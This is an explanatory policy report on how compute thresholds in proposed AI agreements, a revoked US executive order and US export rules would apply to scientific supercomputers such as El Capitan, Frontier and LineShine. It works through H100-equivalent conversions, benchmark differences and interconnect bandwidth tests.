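# Scientific and national-laboratory supercomputers under AI cluster thresholds

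## What the machines are and how agreements define a covered cluster

A supercomputer, also called a high-performance computing (HPC) system, is a machine in which thousands of processors exchange data over a fast network to work on one problem. Governments and research institutes have bought such machines for decades to simulate things they cannot test directly, such as the next century's climate or a nuclear warhead. Most of the largest ones now do the bulk of their arithmetic on the same kinds of chips companies use to train artificial intelligence.

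That overlap becomes a problem once governments try to limit AI by limiting hardware. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and fairly hard to hide, so several proposals and a few legal texts attach duties to any large group of connected chips. The holder may have to declare the group, admit inspectors or keep certain work off it. A covered cluster is a group of chips large and closely connected enough to fall under these duties. The definitions are written mainly with AI companies in mind, but a threshold based on chip count applies equally to clusters used for weather forecasting and for training chatbots.

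### From chip to job queue

A central processing unit (CPU) is a chip that handles a varied stream of instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, which suits both physics and neural networks. In a supercomputer, a GPU is usually called an accelerator. Several chips sit together in a server, or node, and share memory or very fast links. The nodes exchange data over a network called the interconnect, which is described by its bandwidth (how much data passes per second) and its latency (how long a message takes to arrive). Lux, a mid-sized machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has over 4,000 AMD GPUs in over 500 nodes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). That is about eight GPUs per node.

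Weather simulation shows why laboratories pay so much for the interconnect. Each node computes the state of one block of the atmosphere a short time ahead, then swaps the values along the block's edges with the nodes that hold neighbouring blocks. The next step can't begin until these swaps finish, so one late message holds up thousands of processors. AI companies also buy fast networks because training a large neural network across many nodes requires constant data exchange, though in a different pattern.

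Scientists rarely have such a machine to themselves. A research group applies for time and receives an allocation in node-hours, each of which is one node running for one hour. Its members then submit jobs, specifying how many nodes each job needs and for how long. A program called a scheduler queues the jobs and starts each one when enough nodes are free. In one afternoon, the machine may run a climate model, a turbulence study and a search for new alloys, all for different institutions. An AI company's cluster, by contrast, typically serves its owner or a few large tenants. It may spend weeks on one training run, or run finished models around the clock to answer customers' requests, which is called inference.

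These are tendencies, and newer machines follow them less clearly. Lux opened to scientific users in November 2026 with two schedulers: Slurm, which is common in research computing, and Kubernetes, which comes from cloud services. It runs traditional simulation alongside AI training and inference, as The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports, and about half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the US government's programme for AI in science, with the rest going to AMD, which makes the chips. Such a machine would be hard to classify as scientific or commercial.

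### Counting operations

Computers store numbers in formats of different lengths. FP64, or double precision, uses 64 bits and keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits. Simulations have traditionally needed it because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, so AI training mostly uses formats of 16 bits or fewer, such as FP16 and FP8. Shorter numbers take less memory, and a chip with circuits made for them can process many more per second.

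A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on such numbers. FLOP measure how much work a training run took, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast a machine works. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop/s is 10^18. An exascale machine can sustain at least one exaflop/s in FP64 on Linpack, a standard benchmark in which the machine solves a very large system of linear equations.

AI agreements need both measures because they try to limit the work by monitoring the machines that could do it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibiting those above 10^24. By the paper's estimate, sixteen NVIDIA H100s, a widely used AI chip, would reach the lower threshold in 7.3 days and the higher one in two years, running in FP8 at half their theoretical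 speed. Developers would have to count either the raw number of operations or the FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher, so that they could not lower the total by choosing a convenient number format.

The same draft measures machines in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion FP16 operations per second, the capacity of a single H100. To compare chips that favour different formats, it uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), a score that also appears in US export rules:

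TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers multiplied

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, so the formula multiplies by two. An H100 performs 495 trillion operations per second in FP16, which gives a score of 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Because the formula also multiplies by bit length, a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score at both lengths. The formula uses the "non-sparse" rate, which excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations where the chip can skip zeros.

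A reader of the draft could confuse the speed of sixteen H100s, 15,840 trillion operations per second at FP16, with the TPP of a single H100, which is also 15,840. The figures match only because the draft's limit is sixteen chips and TPP multiplies speed by bit length, which is sixteen for FP16. The TPP of sixteen H100s is 253,440.

### The machines

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by Linpack score every June and November. TOP500 (2026) announced on 16 November that the top ten systems had not changed since June, so the June scores in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) are still current. The table lists the five exascale machines and two smaller ones, Fugaku and Alps.

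| Machine | Operator and country | Main mission | Processors | Interconnect | Linpack (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China | Research and engineering | LX2 (CPUs only) | LingQi | 2.198 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, United States | Nuclear weapons stockpile | AMD MI300A (CPU and GPU in one package) | Slingshot-11 | 1.809 |
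| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, United States | Open science | AMD CPUs and MI250X GPUs | Slingshot-11 | 1.353 |
| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, United States | Open science | Intel CPUs and GPUs | Slingshot-11 | 1.012 |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany, under the EU's EuroHPC undertaking | European research, including climate | NVIDIA GH200 (CPU and GPU joined) | InfiniBand NDR200 | 1.000 |
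| Fugaku | RIKEN, Japan | Open science | Fujitsu A64FX (CPUs only) | Tofu D | 0.442 |
| Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, Switzerland | Research and weather forecasting | NVIDIA GH200 | Slingshot-11 | 0.435 |

The US government uses El Capitan, unlike the other machines, to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons (The Express Tribune, 2026). LineShine and Fugaku differ from the rest in having no accelerators. LineShine tops the TOP500 with some 45,000 CPUs of 304 cores each, but it was absent from the ranking until June 2026. Owners submit their machines to the TOP500 voluntarily, so the list is not a reliable inventory, and the absence of other big Chinese systems from the November list doesn't show that none exist.

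A Linpack score is also a poor substitute for the capacity figures in legal texts, because it measures sustained FP64 performance on one task, while most of the definitions below use a theoretical maximum. El Capitan's theoretical FP64 peak is 2.821 exaflop/s, over 50% higher than its Linpack score. The gap widens with shorter number formats. The HPL-MxP benchmark lets machines do part of the work in shorter formats and then correct the answer to the usual accuracy. El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflop/s on it, about nine times its Linpack score. LineShine's result is only 3.6 times its Linpack score, which TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes to its lack of low-precision accelerators. The ranking of these machines therefore depends on the format, and China's LineShine leads only in FP64, the format that matters most for simulation.

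Linpack also overstates how well all of these machines run simulations. On HPCG, a benchmark closer to the irregular memory traffic of real scientific programs, LineShine sustains 0.022 exaflop/s, about one per cent of its Linpack score. Much of what a laboratory buys is memory and network to keep the processors supplied with data, which a measure of arithmetic alone omits.

None of these machines is still among the world's largest concentrations of computing. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, that the biggest known AI data centres hold a total of 15.8 million H100-equivalents, over two million of them at the two largest sites. Only 27 new systems joined the November TOP500, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer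 in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to hardware going to AI data centres. An agreement aimed at the AI frontier could therefore set its limit high enough to exclude every scientific machine, but the best-developed draft agreement sets it very low.

### The definitions that could catch them

That draft is the one by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. It defines a covered chip cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

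- they stand in the same place;
- the links between their servers carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total;
- someone has networked them to run workloads together.

A machine in a single hall meets the first condition regardless of its network. The examples of covered clusters include three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building and "every supercomputer".

The capacity limit is no obstacle to that reading, as El Capitan's HPL-MxP score alone is about a thousand times higher. The definition of an AI chip is more open to argument. The draft describes AI chips as designed primarily for AI, which hardly fits the CPUs in LineShine and Fugaku, but it adds that hardware made for other purposes may count if its owner can effectively repurpose it. Scher and colleagues concede in their commentary that no clear line separates AI chips from others. They rely instead on total capacity, so monitoring applies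 if the chips could be configured to train or run AI models and their combined capacity exceeds the limit. A government could still argue that a CPU-only machine is not covered, and the draft leaves a more precise definition to a future annex.

The limit of sixteen H100-equivalents is low for practical reasons. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit, and anyone who stayed under it would need two years to complete a prohibited training run. The bandwidth threshold is 25 Gbit/s for a similar reason, because that is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Neither number is based on a study of scientific computing. The proposal describes its thresholds as best guesses and says the limit may have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. Article II of the treaty draft that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*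 uses the same cluster definition, with a note that sixteen is already twice the number the book treats as clearly safe.

Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each member state would have to place its covered clusters in declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and interconnects, which it would update at least every 90 days. It would also have to accept continuous on-site verification of how the chips are used. Through domestic law, these obligations would bind every company and laboratory within its jurisdiction. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council. No government has adopted the draft, and the paper proposing it acknowledges that the political will is missing.

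The United States for a time had a reporting duty based on cluster size. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed by President Biden on 30 October 2023, instructed the Commerce Department to require companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. Until the department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to machines in a single data centre with networking of over 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. A cluster had to meet all of these conditions, whereas any one of the MIRI draft's network conditions is enough. The capacity threshold, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s in FP16, is also about 6,300 times MIRI's. The order required reporting but did not limit how the clusters were used.

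In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule for US persons, which include American companies and other organisations as well as individuals. The rule would have kept the computing threshold at 10^20 operations per second, raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s and required quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the proposal. Both texts are now useful mainly as drafting models.

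US export law has a different kind of definition, which is in force. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, defines a "supercomputer" as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or at least 200 petaflop/s in the 32-bit format FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet or less (about the volume of a cube with sides of 10.5 metres). The definition has no bandwidth figure. American and foreign exporters need a licence to supply chips and other controlled items when they know that the items will go into such a machine in China or certain other countries. The definition does not require the owner of a supercomputer in California to declare it.

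The preference for FP64 is older than the current concern with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an earlier measure in the same regulations, Adjusted Peak Performance, to count only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Officials introduced it to identify the high-end computers with the most significant national security uses, and they judged double-precision arithmetic the most meaningful measure, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). FP64 performance is a poor measure of AI hardware. CHIE-4, a machine that the Japanese company SoftBank built from NVIDIA's B200 chips, scores only 0.135 exaflop/s on Linpack but 3.3 on HPL-MxP, over twenty times as much. A definition in FP64 therefore makes laboratory machines look large relative to AI companies' machines, which is roughly the reverse of what an AI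 agreement needs.

### Exempt, cover or sort by interconnect

Negotiators who start from texts like these can treat scientific machines in three ways. One is to exempt particular machines, owners or purposes by name. A state that simulates nuclear weapons on its largest computer has an obvious motive to ask for such an exemption. The MIRI draft doesn't offer one. Its carve-outs, such as those for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, apply to training runs and don't change the status of the machine.

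Agreements can cover scientific and national-laboratory supercomputers like any other cluster, as the current draft does. At facilities that matter to national security, the draft softens the consequences by allowing more automated checks and giving foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but they insist that someone would still have to verify that no dangerous AI work goes on at their facilities.

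Negotiators could also decide which machines are covered by the speed of the links between nodes. The figures of 25, 100 and 300 Gbit/s could be a starting point for such a test, but the MIRI draft would have to make bandwidth a necessary condition for coverage. It is now one of several sufficient conditions, so a slow network would not exempt a machine whose chips are in one building. American export officials once considered including interconnect bandwidth in their own formula. According to the Federal Register in 2006, all the alternatives they considered either raised problems of definition or required even more proprietary data from manufacturers than the formula they were replacing.

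## Measuring a supercomputer against a capacity threshold

Whichever way negotiators treat scientific machines, they first need a rule that turns a hall full of assorted processors into one number. In the unit of the MIRI draft, the conversion takes one line:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip (in trillions) × bit length ÷ 15,840

A machine's size in H100 equivalents is its total processing performance (TPP) divided by that of a single H100. The factor of two in the official TPP formula is omitted because the speeds manufacturers publish already include it. Each input has several defensible values, and depending on which are used, the result for El Capitan ranges from 70 to 44,000.

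### El Capitan worked through

The first step is to find the chip count. The TOP500 publishes cores rather than chips, and its totals combine CPU cores with the processing blocks of GPUs (The Next Platform, 2025). Dividing the total by the number of cores and blocks per chip gives the chip count. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* for a dataset of about 500 machines and checked it on systems with known chip counts. Each MI300A chip in El Capitan has 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU blocks, 252 in all, so the 11,340,000 cores in the list correspond to 45,000 chips. The core count in the machine's HPL-MxP entry corresponds to 43,808 chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) give 44,000 in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*. These figures differ by less than 3%, and 44,500 is a fair middle value.

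The second input is speed. AMD's nominal rate for the MI300A is about 981 teraflop/s in dense (non-sparse) FP16. This gives:

44,500 × 981 × 16 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 44,000 H100-equivalents

One MI300A is thus equivalent to almost exactly one H100. In an outside estimate, Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan at 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, the largest cluster they knew of in March 2025, which had 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats. That gives El Capitan 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, the same as 44,500 chips at 981 teraflop/s each.

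The Linpack score leads to a very different result:

1,809,000 × 64 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 7,300 H100-equivalents

Most of this sixfold gap comes from the number format. The TPP would be the same in both formats if the MI300A were four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, but it is almost sixteen times as fast because it has circuits that multiply whole blocks of low-precision numbers at once. The supercomputer's theoretical FP64 peak of 2.821 exaflop/s therefore converts to only 11,400 H100-equivalents. The rest of the gap, from 11,400 down to 7,300, is the difference between that theoretical peak and the machine's Linpack result.

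### The other machines

The same division of cores gives about 38,400 accelerators for Frontier and 23,500 for JUPITER, and about 159,000 processors for Fugaku and 45,400 for LineShine. The table converts each system's theoretical peak and its scores on the three benchmarks in TOP500's June results into H100-equivalents. The HPL-MxP conversion is simplified by treating all operations as 16-bit.

| Machine | FP16 peak, dense | FP64 peak | Linpack | HPL-MxP | HPCG |
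|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 11,400 | 7,300 | 16,900 | 70 |
| JUPITER Booster | 23,500 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | no score |
| Frontier | 14,900 | 8,300 | 5,500 | 11,500 | 57 |
| LineShine | about 11,000 (estimate) | 11,100 | 8,900 | 8,000 | 89 |
| Fugaku | 2,200 | 2,200 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 65 |

Each of JUPITER's chips contains the equivalent of one H100, so its chip count is also its capacity in H100 equivalents. It has a lower Linpack score than Frontier but about 60% more FP16 capacity. Fugaku's CPUs run exactly twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, which is why its first two figures are the same. The estimate for LineShine assumes that its CPUs do the same. Its HPL-MxP score is consistent with this assumption, but a published FP16 rate for the LX2 chip could change the estimate.

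LineShine and El Capitan have nearly the same number of chips and nearly the same FP64 peak, but on this estimate El Capitan has four times the FP16 capacity. The Chinese and American machines would therefore count as equals under a treaty that measured capacity in FP64, but not under one that used FP16.

"H100-equivalent" has more than one meaning. Pilz and colleagues take each machine's speed in the shortest format its chips support, down to 8 bits, and divide it by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its FP16 speed. Frontier's older accelerators are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so this method lowers Frontier from 14,900 H100-equivalents to about 7,400. The choice of unit also shifts the balance between countries. The Chinese systems in the dataset had a combined 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025, or 110,000 H100-equivalents by the paper's method. In the MIRI draft's FP16 unit, they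 would come to about 190,000, while the American total would rise much less, from 850,000 to about 920,000. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the totals are far too low, but better data would probably show the same effect of the unit. Chinese and American negotiators would therefore have opposite preferences about which unit to use.

### Operations that the chip skips

For recent NVIDIA and AMD accelerators, the advertised "sparse" rates are double the dense ones. These chips can skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, and the sparse rate counts the skipped operations as if they were performed. The doubling is of limited use for training because developers must first impose that pattern of zeros on the network, which they do mainly to run finished models more cheaply.

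The American executive order of 2023 set its line at 10^20 operations per second. It fixed no number format and gave no rule for sparse rates. The capacity of El Capitan, in operations per second, then depends on both choices:

| | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 4.4 × 10^19 | 8.7 × 10^19 |
| FP8 | 8.7 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^20 |

El Capitan is well above the threshold in sparse FP8, but below it in sparse FP16 and in both formats on dense counting. JUPITER is just below the threshold in sparse FP8, at 9.3 × 10^19. The order referred to capacity for training AI, which favours the dense figures, but a regulator who took "theoretical maximum" literally could have used the sparse FP8 figure. Lawrence Livermore would then have had to determine whether El Capitan, a machine for nuclear weapons work, was subject to an AI reporting duty.

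A limit in TPP avoids the choice between FP16 and FP8, since El Capitan scores 44,000 H100-equivalents in both, and the choice between dense and sparse rates, since the formula leaves out sparse rates. A limit in plain operations per second becomes easier to exceed whenever manufacturers introduce a shorter format. Lux, the new machine at Oak Ridge, peaks at 20 exaflop/s in FP8 and 40 in the 4-bit format FP4, according to Tom's Hardware, but both figures convert to about 10,100 H100-equivalents in TPP. Its 317 petaflop/s in FP64 convert to 1,300.

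### What the benchmarks measure

Inspectors could watch a supercomputer run a benchmark, but the three benchmarks measure quite different things, and none of them is an AI training workload. Using a measured score therefore may not avoid these disputes.

Linpack solves a system of equations in which almost every coefficient is nonzero. Most of the work is multiplying large blocks of numbers, and the processors do many operations on each number they fetch from memory, so the score comes fairly close to the theoretical peak. The gap depends on the machine and the skill of its operators. LineShine reaches 80% of its FP64 peak, El Capitan 64% and Aurora 51%.

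HPL-MxP is the closest of the three to AI arithmetic because it does the heavy multiplication in low-precision formats. El Capitan ranks first, followed by Aurora at 11.6 exaflop/s and Frontier at 11.4. LineShine and JUPITER are practically tied at 7.92, although LineShine is more than twice as fast on Linpack. The benchmark understates the peak speed of some machines much more than others. Frontier's score is about 77% of its dense FP16 peak, while El Capitan's is only 38%.

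HPCG solves equations whose coefficients are nearly all zero, as in many physical simulations where each point interacts only with its neighbours. The processors do few operations on each number and spend most of their time waiting for memory. In the HPCG ranking, LineShine is followed by El Capitan with 17.4 petaflop/s, Fugaku with 16.0, Frontier with 14.1 and, further down, Aurora with 5.6. Fugaku almost matches El Capitan on this test, with a quarter of its Linpack score. HPCG may be the most informative of the three results for a laboratory choosing a machine for fluid dynamics, but it is useless as a measure of AI capacity because it would make El Capitan equal to 70 H100s.

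Measured scores have another weakness in an agreement, because the owner controls the test. A laboratory that wanted to stay below a limit could tune its software badly or run the benchmark on only part of the machine. Partial runs are already normal and need not indicate evasion. Aurora's HPL-MxP entry, for example, used 8.2 million cores, while its Linpack entry used 9.3 million.

Theoretical peak speed is also a flawed measure. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X, a close relative of the chip in El Capitan, was less useful for large-scale training than the H100 despite its higher theoretical speed, because its software was less mature. Peak speed is also a poor indicator of how well a chip runs finished models, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's H20, designed for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's peak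 speed but performs comparably on some inference work. A limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, measured by peak speed, would allow about 112 H20s.

Even so, the peak is the better basis for a threshold. Inspectors can work it out from a list of parts, and poor software can't lower it. It overstates what some machines could do for AI, but the agreement can correct for that later based on what those machines actually run.

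### Sixteen, ten thousand, a hundred thousand

The MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents corresponds to 3.96 petaflop/s if one converts from FP64. In the June list, the system ranked 313th scored 4.66 petaflop/s on Linpack and the 364th scored 3.82, so by Linpack score alone, between 313 and 363 of the 500 systems exceed the limit. The true number is higher. For example, KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, ranked 446th with 3.05 petaflop/s, which converts to twelve H100-equivalents, but its core count shows that it has 64 GH200 chips, four times the limit. The November list contains 291 systems with accelerators, and very probably all of them exceed the limit.

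Those are only the machines whose owners entered the ranking. The Next Platform names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among those that did not enter in 2025. Smaller university clusters fall far below the ranking's entry level, now 2.857 petaflop/s, but a limit of sixteen can cover them too. An agreement with this limit would bring hundreds of research institutions, perhaps many more, under continuous inspection. The big machines exceed the limit even on HPCG, the benchmark on which they score lowest.

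The threshold in the American export definition of a supercomputer falls between the extremes, at 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or about 400 H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware counts 27 systems in the November list that reach at least 100 petaflop/s on Linpack, though the definition also limits the machine's volume.

No text discussed so far uses a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it is a useful middle value because coverage at that level depends almost entirely on the counting method. If negotiators counted Linpack results, no machine in the list would be covered, and LineShine would come closest with 8,900. If they used the theoretical FP64 peak, El Capitan and LineShine would be covered. If they took each machine's highest dense TPP in any format, at least eight research and simulation machines would be covered. El Capitan, JUPITER and Frontier pass in FP16, and LineShine passes on its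 FP64 peak. Aurora's HPL-MxP score alone comes to 11,700 H100-equivalents. HPC7, which the Italian energy company Eni runs on the same chips as El Capitan, comes to about 13,600. Alps has 10,400 GH200 chips in its list entry and Lux has 10,100 H100-equivalents, so both pass by only a few per cent, and a rounding rule or a cabinet of broken nodes could determine whether they are covered.

None of the machines reaches a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the level set by the 2023 order, when capacity is measured by dense FP16 performance. El Capitan has less than half the required capacity.

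The largest commercial clusters are far beyond this scale. ITPro reported Epoch AI's total for the top two sites as 2,120,369 H100-equivalents, so the larger one has at least 1.06 million. El Capitan has at most about 4% of that, compared with 22% of the largest cluster's capacity in March 2025. Ordinary purchases now reach El Capitan's size too. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe a first order of 18,000 of NVIDIA's newest chips by Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. At their rate of 2.5 H100s per GB200, that is about 45,000 H100-equivalents. In 2025 they judged that exporting tens of thousands of chips would be a manageable risk if the aim was to keep frontier AI development in the United States, but noted that this many would still be enough to model nuclear weapons.

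Whether a limit of 100,000 would also leave out dangerous AI work is a separate matter, and MIRI's answer is that it would.

### A threshold that moves with the leader

Epoch AI chooses which machines to track by relative size. Pilz and colleagues included a system if, on the day it began operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the largest AI machine at the time. They compared dense theoretical peaks, using the highest rate in 32-, 16- or 8-bit formats. As the largest machines grew, the limit rose from below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 to 2,000 in March 2025. Epoch AI has since fixed the limit at 1,000 H100-equivalents for systems that opened after 2024, based on the size of the largest machine at the end of that year (*GPU Clusters Documentation*, 2025).

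If an agreement kept the 1% rule and reapplied it to existing machines, the limit today would be at least 10,600 H100-equivalents, because the leading machine has at least 1.06 million. At 10,600, Alps and Lux would fall below the limit, and LineShine would stay above it by a few hundred. The performance of the leading AI machines doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, and if that continued, El Capitan would fall below 1% in about a year and a half. Government and university machines as a group would keep falling below the limit, because the largest of them grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for company machines.

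A relative limit is attractive to laboratories because their machines would leave the agreement as they aged, and no government would have to argue for an exemption. The rule suits a database that tries to follow the frontier with limited staff, but it works much less well as a safety limit, because a cluster that can train a dangerous model can still do so after someone else builds a bigger one. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data quickly raise the capability of models trained with a given amount of computing, so an absolute limit would have to fall over time to give the same protection, while a relative one rises as the largest clusters grow. A relative limit also encourages expansion, since each new record cluster frees smaller ones from supervision. If an agreement succeeded in shutting down the largest clusters, the limit would drop and old research machines would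 be covered by the agreement again.

It is also hard in practice to know who the leader is. Epoch AI estimates that its dataset covered 43% of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, with particularly poor coverage of Chinese companies. A treaty body would have inspectors and compulsory registers, which Epoch AI lacks, but it would still have to base everyone's limit on the machine whose owner has the most reason to be secretive. A fixed number would avoid this problem, and the parties could review it every year or two and raise or lower it.

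### What a counting rule should specify

Whether the limit is fixed or moving, the most defensible measure is each chip's highest dense TPP in any supported format, summed over all the chips. This prevents an owner from choosing a format that understates the machine's capacity. The rule must also specify a clock speed. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) calculates theoretical peaks from the advertised clock rate and notes that some processors run faster in turbo mode, so two honest declarations of the same CPU-only machine could differ. The parties could settle this with a common table that assigns one score to each chip model, including CPUs if the agreement counts them.

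Whether a supercomputer exceeds a threshold depends on where its boundary is drawn as well as on its chips. Lux, with about 10,100 H100-equivalents, is in the same computing facility as Frontier, which has about 14,900. Together they have about 25,000, so a limit of 20,000 would cover the site but neither machine alone. Pilz and colleagues considered counting by building, by campus, by a fixed distance or by the ability to train a model together. They chose the campus because a single building can be too narrow and public information rarely shows how buildings are connected. An inspectorate could find out how they are connected, but it would still have to decide whether two machines with separate networks and users are one cluster.

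Owners also replace and extend their machines, often in stages. Epoch AI opens a new entry when an upgrade raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips. An agreement could require a new declaration in the same cases, but it would need a stricter rule for machines just under the limit. Alps, for example, could gain 20% without a new entry, and that would put it over a limit of 12,000.

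## Whether an interconnect test separates science from AI

Interconnect speed is a poor way to separate AI clusters from scientific supercomputers, because AI training and the simulations that justify buying a supercomputer both need fast links.

### What training sends

The usual way to spread training over many chips is to make several copies of the model, called replicas. Each replica processes its own share of the training examples and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to adjust the model. The replicas average their gradients before starting the next step, which keeps them identical. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) put the minimum traffic at twice the gradient's size per replica per step, because each replica sends its own gradient and receives the average.

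A model with 70 billion parameters in 16-bit numbers has a gradient of 140 GB, so each replica moves 280 GB at every step. How long this takes depends on the links:

| Bandwidth available to the replica | Time to move 280 GB |
|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | 90 seconds |
| 100 Gbit/s | 22 seconds |
| 300 Gbit/s | 7.5 seconds |
| 800 Gbit/s | 2.8 seconds |
| 3,200 Gbit/s | 0.7 seconds |

If the arithmetic of one step takes ten seconds and the exchange starts only afterwards, the chips are idle 90% of the time at 25 Gbit/s and 22% of the time at 800 Gbit/s. In practice, developers keep idle time below these figures. Network cards send and receive simultaneously, which can halve the exchange times, and much of the exchange can overlap with the arithmetic. A replica that occupies sixteen nodes can also use the links of all sixteen.

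Scher and Thiergart work through a larger case, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each replica ran on 128 H100s, a step took 6.2 seconds, and the gradient was about 810 GB, so each replica needed an average of 131 GB/s in each direction for gradients. Spread over sixteen eight-chip servers, that is about 65 Gbit/s per server. The actual requirement was higher because gradients travel in bursts and the chips within a replica also exchange intermediate results. Still, the average for gradients alone is below two of the three bandwidth thresholds in the published definitions.

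### What simulation sends

Simulations use the network in at least three ways, which stress different parts of it. The most familiar is the boundary exchange described earlier for weather models. A cubic block with n points per side contains n³ points but swaps only the 6n² on its faces. If a laboratory spreads the same problem over eight times as many nodes, each block's side halves and the traffic per unit of arithmetic doubles. Designers therefore prefer nodes with several processors, which hold bigger blocks. *QPACE 2 and Domain Decomposition on the Intel Xeon Phi* (2015) gives this reason for the design of a quark-physics machine. Its nodes had 13.6 GB/s (109 Gbit/s) of network bandwidth to match the needs of that one application.

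Many programs also compute global sums. A solver may have to add up the remaining error across the whole machine to check whether it should continue. Each node contributes a single eight-byte number, which takes almost no bandwidth, but every node waits for the result, so latency determines how long the sum takes.

Turbulence codes often use a much more demanding method that describes the flow as a sum of waves. This requires a calculation along entire lines of points in each of the three directions. No node holds complete lines in all directions, so the machine has to transpose the array several times per step, redistributing nearly all of it among the nodes each time.

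If each node holds a block of 1,000 points per side, at eight bytes per point, one variable takes 8 GB. A boundary exchange one layer deep sends 48 MB, which takes half a millisecond at 800 Gbit/s. A transpose sends almost all 8 GB and takes 80 milliseconds. An El Capitan node could read the same 8 GB from its own memory in about 0.4 milliseconds, based on the memory speeds that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory publishes. A turbulence code that uses transposes is therefore likely to be short of bandwidth even on the best networks available.

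### What the laboratories bought

The *Frontier User Guide*, from Oak Ridge's computing facility (OLCF), lists four 200 Gbit/s network cards per node. Their total of 800 Gbit/s is 32 times the MIRI draft's figure of 25 Gbit/s. El Capitan has the same arrangement, and so does JUPITER, according to slides published by ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes eight 200 Gbit/s interfaces per node in LineShine. For comparison, NVIDIA's standard eight-chip H100 server has one 400 Gbit/s card per chip.

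| Machine | Links per node | Gbit/s per node | Gbit/s per main chip | Gbit/s per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 4 × 200 | 800 | 200 | about 500 |
| El Capitan | 4 × 200 | 800 | 200 | about 200 |
| JUPITER Booster | 4 × 200 | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| LineShine | 8 × 200 | 1,600 | 800 | about 3,300 |
| H100 server | 8 × 400 | 3,200 | 400 | 400 |

Per node, the AI server has two to four times the bandwidth of the scientific machines, but it also has more chips. Per chip, LineShine has twice as much as the AI server and the other three have half as much. The last column divides bandwidth by AI capacity, which puts El Capitan and JUPITER below the AI server and Frontier and LineShine above it. No cut-off for bandwidth per chip or per unit of AI capacity separates the scientific machines from the AI server. A per-node cut-off does, but mostly because of the number of chips in each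 node. NVIDIA's newer AI systems have 800 Gbit/s per chip, which widens the gap in raw speed for now.

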